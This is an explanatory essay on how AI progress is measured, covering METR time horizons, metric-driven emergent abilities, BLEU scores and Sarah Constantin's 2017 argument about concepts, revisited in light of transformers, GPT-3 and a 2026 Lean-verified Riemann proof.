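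METR's time-horizon graph has become the best-known graph of AI progress. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

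The doubling time of this horizon has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At the 2025 rate horizons grow about 6.5-fold in a year, against a little over threefold at the historical rate. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might cause a leap in 2025, but saw somewhat faster progress without any very large jump. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but had become harder to measure.

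The choice of tasks affects these figures. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, though the models were the same.

Uncertainty about human completion times affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and differences between the people tested. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people tested would change them by a factor of 2.3.

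Horizons also look much shorter on everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work with horizons projected from capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. These projections are not METR's measurements, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the doubling time as the pace of progress in all kinds of work.

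### Jumps that depend on the measure

Constantin's mistake about ImageNet has a close parallel in research on language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On many tasks, models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved abruptly. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

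Steady improvement on single words can look like a long failure followed by a sudden success if a test gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose each answer has ten words. A model that gets each word right half the time passes about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per word it passes 11% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%. A metric that gives credit for each word would show a gradual rise.

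This explains many emergent abilities but probably not all. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review the later research and find that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not others. In some experiments, researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, and the runs split into those that acquire the ability and those that don't. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though each run changes abruptly.

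The ten-word example also connects time horizons with Constantin's error scale. In a simple model that Toby Ord has proposed, an AI has the same chance of failing at every step of a task. If that chance is *e*, the AI's success rate falls to one half after *n* steps, where:

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 1/2, so *n* is about 0.69/*e*

An AI that fails at 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138. The exponential curve of METR's horizons and a straight line in negative log error can therefore describe the same progress. Real AI agents can notice and fix their mistakes, so the model is only approximate, but it shows that the shape of a curve means little without its scale.

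### Does any scale have equal steps?

Gregory Lewis (2026) takes this problem much further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that equal steps on an AI scale are equal increases in ability. A higher score usually means a better model, but the size of the difference between two scores may mean very little.

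Lewis's most striking example is time horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks it more natural to take the logarithm, because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. On that scale, the exponential growth in time horizons becomes roughly a straight line.

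Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each multiple of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed the easy range before March 2025, when METR put the best horizon at about 50 minutes, so part of the speed-up that METR saw in 2024 may come from this uneven rise in task difficulty.

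Epoch AI's index faces a similar objection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the formula behind it, in which a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is the steepness of the test, or how sharply scores rise with capability, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The shape of this curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. When *a* is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% represents one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% represents two. Lewis notes that other shapes fit the data about as well, though switching shapes changes the overall trend only slightly.

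Lewis is more worried about changes in the tests. From 2024 on, new benchmarks concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and they separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did. The 2024 speed-up could partly reflect this shift. METR's tasks changed in a similar way as models moved from very short tasks to longer ones, so the two measures may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such shift, showed no speed-up. Lewis admits this evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern. The benchmark shift also can't explain the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026, two years later, although that estimate relies partly on the same index.

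One way to avoid the problem of scale is to measure how long rivals took to match a new result. Stretching or squeezing an axis changes the size of a gap, but not which system scored higher or when. In 2012 no image system built on older methods came close to AlexNet, which supports Constantin's view that deep learning was a break. Among companies that all use deep learning, leads have been short. In late 2025 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the ten best models, from several developers, within about 0.2 units of one another. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a lead of 0.2 units amounted to less than five months of progress.

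## Did the trends show anything about general AI?

Constantin doubted that deep learning was on its way to general AI, largely because by early 2017 it had not improved performance on language tasks as sharply as AlexNet had improved image recognition.

### Analogies, questions and paraphrases

An SAT analogy question gives a pair of words, such as "mason" and "stone", and asks which other pair has the same relation, such as "carpenter" and "wood". Programs had improved on these questions at a roughly steady rate without using deep learning, and Constantin reports that they had reached about the level of the average US college applicant.

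Question-answering scores jumped around 2006, years before researchers applied neural networks to the task. The first neural systems, in 2014, were not a large improvement on the best models of 2013. The best score on paraphrases came from matrix factorisation, which compresses a large table of word statistics into a few underlying factors.

Only the question-answering and paraphrase records include both deep learning and older methods. The analogy graph contains no deep learning systems, so it can't show whether deep learning would have beaten the trend. In question answering, neural networks had only about two years of results.

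### What a BLEU score measures

Translation was harder to judge because of the BLEU score. To compute it, a program counts what share of the words in a machine's translation also appear in a human reference translation. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words, then combines the four shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄:

BLEU = length penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose the reference is "the last train to Paris leaves at nine". One system writes "departs" instead of "leaves", which is correct, and another writes "ten" instead of "nine", which is wrong.

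| Matching runs of | "… departs at nine" | "… leaves at ten" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 2 words | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 words | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 words | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The wrong translation gets the higher score because its error comes at the end, where it interrupts fewer runs of matching words. Over thousands of sentences such accidents partly cancel out, so BLEU can still rank systems that translate the same text. It is much less useful for comparing scores from different texts.

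In the OpenMT contests, the top score for Arabic into English fell from 0.48 in 2008 to 0.40 in 2012, while the top score for Chinese into English rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Harder test sentences are a more likely cause of the Arabic decline than worse systems. Scores also vary by language, and the best 2012 score for Korean into English was only 0.11. OpenMT supplied four reference translations for each sentence and counted a match with any of them, which raises scores. Google's 2016 results, 0.404 for English into French and 0.263 for English into German, used one reference.

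Constantin concluded that it was unclear whether neural networks improved BLEU scores, and conceded that BLEU might be a poor measure of quality. But on the same English–German test that Google used, a strong older phrase-based system had scored 0.207, clearly below Google's neural system.

Human raters also preferred Google's neural system. Constantin reports that they rated its translations 60–87% better, but those percentages are the share of the gap between Google's old system and human translators that the new system closed. For English into Spanish, raters gave the old system 4.89 out of 6, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. Translation was therefore probably a third field where deep learning had made a large difference by the time Constantin wrote, although the contest scores did not show it.

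### From the records to general AI

Constantin suggested that deep learning might suit sensory data better than symbols. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, seemed to resemble the brain's sensory cortex, so their success with pictures and sound was unsurprising. Working with concepts, symbols and principles might need a different approach.

A video of DeepMind's Atari player at Breakout seemed to support this. The player had discovered the excellent strategy of tunneling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball around behind it. But its paddle jerked about instead of moving to where the ball would land. Constantin took this as a sign that the player did not know the law of reflection, and called its learning creative but not conceptual. This is weak evidence, because Breakout deducts no points for wasted movement. Even if a player could predict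 the ball perfectly, training would do little to keep its paddle still.

Brundage made a stronger argument, which Constantin endorsed. Researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems, but not for building general ones. DeepMind's method could learn dozens of Atari games, but it trained a separate network for each. Transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, had not yet had a success comparable to AlphaGo. Constantin also couldn't find any measure of ability across different fields, so she had no trend in generality to extrapolate.

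Constantin therefore concluded only that there was no evidence that general AI was coming soon, not that there was evidence against it. How much this lack of evidence should count depends on how likely such evidence was to appear by 2017 if general AI was close.

The language records justified slightly more doubt about general AI, but not confidence that it was far away. In an example with invented numbers, an imagined person starts with a 20% chance that existing methods will soon lead to general AI. They put the chance of a visible break in the records by 2016 at 40% if the methods will, and 20% if they won't. Seeing no break then lowers their estimate for general AI from 20% to about 16%. The true effect may have been even smaller, because neural networks had such a short history on these tasks.

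### The argument about concepts

On 21 February 2017, a day after the follow-up on image recognition, Constantin predicted in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* that if general AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Enlarging existing deep learning systems and gradually modifying them would not be enough, Constantin argued. This went further than the follow-up because it was a claim about what deep learning lacks, and it rested on logic instead of performance records.

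The argument starts with general statements. Predicting that the next man will die after seeing 999 men die is induction from data. Concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are mortal is deduction, and it needs a statement about *all* men. Logicians write general statements with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". In simple logic with only "and", "or" and "not", we can state that Socrates is mortal and Plato is mortal, but not that everyone is.

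A system that learns from data has to attach probabilities to its statements, and quantifiers make that difficult. To give "all men are mortal" a probability, one has to know what counts as a man. Constantin imagines a system whose raw data are images of 64 by 64 pixels. It might cluster similar images, and one cluster might contain most pictures of men. Constantin calls such a cluster a percept. If the camera's resolution then increases to 128 by 128 pixels, the old clusters no longer apply, and the new ones may not pick out the same men. A concept, in Constantin's sense, still works after such a change.

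Constantin next extended the argument to neural networks, treating them as simplified Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. Nobody knew a coherent, general way to handle quantified statements in Bayesian networks, so nobody knew how to do it in neural networks either. Constantin allowed one exception. A commenter had pointed out that some calculations that can fail in general Bayesian networks work in simpler neural ones, so the restriction to neural networks might make the problem easier.

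The weakest step in Constantin's argument is the inference from what researchers know how to build to what a network can learn, because training might produce concepts that nobody designed. Constantin considered this possibility but doubted it for two reasons. Convolutional networks succeed at vision partly because their designers understood something about images, for example that they are mostly smooth. And in drug discovery, larger screening programmes and more molecular data had not reliably led to more successful drugs. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt, but the case against learned concepts depends far more on these analogies than on logic.

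Constantin also ranked past advances to explain what "breakthrough" meant:

| Rank | Advance | Constantin's date |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Neural networks | 1957 |
| Major | Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each connection should change in training | 1986, corrected to 1974 |
| Minor | LSTMs, networks with a memory for sequences | 1997 |
| Minor | Convolutional networks | 1998 |
| Minor | Neural Turing machines, networks with a separate memory they can read and write | 2016 |

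Some people had told Constantin that general AI would not need even minor advances. Constantin thought that very unlikely but did not rule out general AI. Constantin also named two lines of research that might produce machines able to learn concepts.

### A request for a test

In April 2017, a LessWrong user objected that Constantin had given little tangible evidence that networks don't learn concepts, and gave three examples where they seemed to do so.

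In one, researchers had trained a network to generate faces, with each face represented as a list of numbers. By comparing the average list for faces with glasses to the average for faces without, they could add glasses to a new face and leave the rest nearly unchanged. Another network, trained only on flat pictures, had learned a number that controls which way a head is turned.

The newest example had come from OpenAI that morning. Its researchers had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative, though they had not trained the network to detect sentiment.

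These examples weaken Constantin's second argument, her doubt that networks would find useful abstractions without human help. They don't settle whether the abstractions were concepts. "Wearing glasses" could be a very good percept, a direction along which similar pictures lie, and none of the three networks handled a statement about all faces or all reviews. Another commenter was unimpressed by the sentiment unit because sentiment obviously helps predict the next words of a review.

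The reply's best contribution was its proposal to agree in advance on problems that would require concepts, and to change one's mind if neural networks solved them. Without such a test, people could redefine "concept" after every success, and the claim that networks lack concepts could never be proven wrong. Constantin's essay doesn't include a test of this kind, although its emphasis on quantifiers suggests one.

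### The transformer

In June 2017, less than four months after the essay, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Nearly all large language models since then have used this design or a close variant.

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries along a running summary. In a transformer, every token can draw directly on other tokens. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, it compares the token's query with the key of each token *j*:

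weight of *j* for *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), divided by the sum of these terms over all *j*

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the word "are" can give most of its weight to "keys", however many words stand between them. During training the network also handles all the tokens at once instead of in sequence, which suits GPUs and made it practical to train much larger models.

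Constantin ranked advances by what kind of thing they were, which makes the transformer a minor one. It is a type of network architecture, like the LSTM and the convolutional network, and is trained with backpropagation. Attention was already a few years old when the transformer appeared, and Google's 2016 translation system used it. One could still call the transformer a major advance because of its consequences.

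Whether this supports the essay depends on what counts as a "breakthrough". Constantin's examples included both major and minor advances. If a minor advance is enough, the prediction came true almost at once, but it was a modest one. The argument about concepts requires a much bigger advance, because Constantin suspected that people would have to understand concepts "on an algorithmic level" before they could train a machine to learn them. The transformer's designers wanted a translation system that was better and quicker to train, and they had no theory of concepts. Their system scored 0.284 on the English–German test where Google's earlier system had scored 0.263.

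Language then became the field with the largest gains. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a large transformer trained to predict text, answered 65% of a standard set of SAT analogies correctly after seeing a few examples, compared with 57% for the average college applicant. OpenAI hadn't built GPT-3 for analogies, so the result also showed some of the transfer between tasks that Brundage had found missing. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later said that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large, because researchers lacked ideas. He said that after GPT-3, training a bigger model improved performance on many practical tasks, and better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", at least for the time being.

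This is close to the opposite of what Constantin expected. The language records of early 2017 came from methods that were about to become obsolete, and extrapolations from them proved wrong within a few years.

### A proof about all the zeros

The quantifier argument met its hardest test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Lean, the formal language of the proof, has a standard library that states the hypothesis roughly like this:

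for all complex numbers *s*: if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and there exists no natural number *n* with *s* = −2(*n* + 1), then the real part of *s* is 1/2

The Riemann hypothesis contains both of Constantin's quantifiers. It also illustrates the difference between induction and deduction better than the syllogism about mortal men does. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found every one where the hypothesis predicts, but no number of checked cases can prove a statement about all of them. The proof runs to 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

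After this, it is very hard to argue that deep learning systems can't reason with general statements. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Part of Constantin's puzzle remains unsolved. A system does not need a coherent way to assign probabilities to quantified statements if it can write candidate steps and use Lean to reject the invalid ones. The essay wrongly assumed that researchers had to solve this theoretical problem before machines could do the reasoning. Mathematics also avoids the camera problem, because a complex number has an exact definition that does not change when someone upgrades the equipment, whereas the concept "man" has to be learned from messy data. The proof is therefore strong evidence about deduction but weaker evidence about forming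 concepts from raw experience.

### Tasks without a checker

There is still a case for doubt about general AI, but it now rests on different grounds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on capability.

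Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. If it tries 60 times and a checker picks out any correct answer, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Without a checker, picking one of the 60 answers at random still gives only a 5% chance. Willison (2024) quoted an analysis that made the same distinction about models that spend more compute on each answer. According to the analysis, the extra compute helps with problems that have clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematics, as contrasted with tasks such as writing.

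The Riemann proof is an extreme case of a checkable task, so it is weak evidence of how well AI can choose a business strategy or judge a novel. The faster progress that Epoch AI measured since 2024 was also mostly in programming and mathematics. If general AI has to do most of the mental work humans can do, it will have to do much work that no program can check the way Lean checks proofs.

This doubt differs from Constantin's and is in one respect the reverse. In 2017 Constantin wrote that deep learning was strong with sensory data but seemed weak with symbols and principles. Mathematics is highly symbolic, and it is now among AI's strongest fields.

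### How Constantin's view changed

Constantin's own position also changed. In *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, published in October 2017, Constantin (2017) described an intuition that machine learning was not addressing some functions of the human mind, and began to sort those functions, starting with effortful and effortless thinking.

By February 2019, fluent language was no longer beyond AI. OpenAI had just released samples from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) found that they looked entirely normal to someone skimming. Careful reading revealed absurdities, such as unicorns named for their single horn that had four horns a sentence later, and a fantasy battle in which the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk. Constantin concluded that machines could now do effortless pattern recognition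 in language but generally still couldn't reason explicitly. This was a fair description of GPT-2 and easier to test than the claim about concepts, but it no longer holds for later models.

Constantin returned to the concern about concepts in April 2023 in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, arguing that AI that could pursue its own goals was probably more than ten years away. According to readers' summaries on LessWrong, she doubted whether existing methods would give machines a model of the world or an understanding of cause and effect. She also doubted whether those methods would give machines goals that stay the same when their picture of the world changes, which is the 64-pixel problem applied to goals.

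A year later, in *Rethinking AI* (May 2024), Constantin withdrew the earlier essay's main argument. Constantin was no longer sceptical that machine learning was on track to acquire what makes human intelligence special, and now thought the industry would probably build minds as fully intelligent as human ones sooner or later.

The reasons had little to do with concepts or benchmark trends. Constantin had assumed that nobody would pay for expensive, unfashionable approaches, but then investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI-trained robots. With so much money being invested, Constantin reasoned, someone with a halfway credible plan for a better method would get the chance to try it.

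Constantin still held that no current model had real agency, and that a language model trained only on digital data would not master the physical world. She also distinguished "blind" scaling from the insight needed to go beyond it. So her view in 2024 had changed mainly on whether people would find and fund the missing ideas, and much less on whether any were missing.
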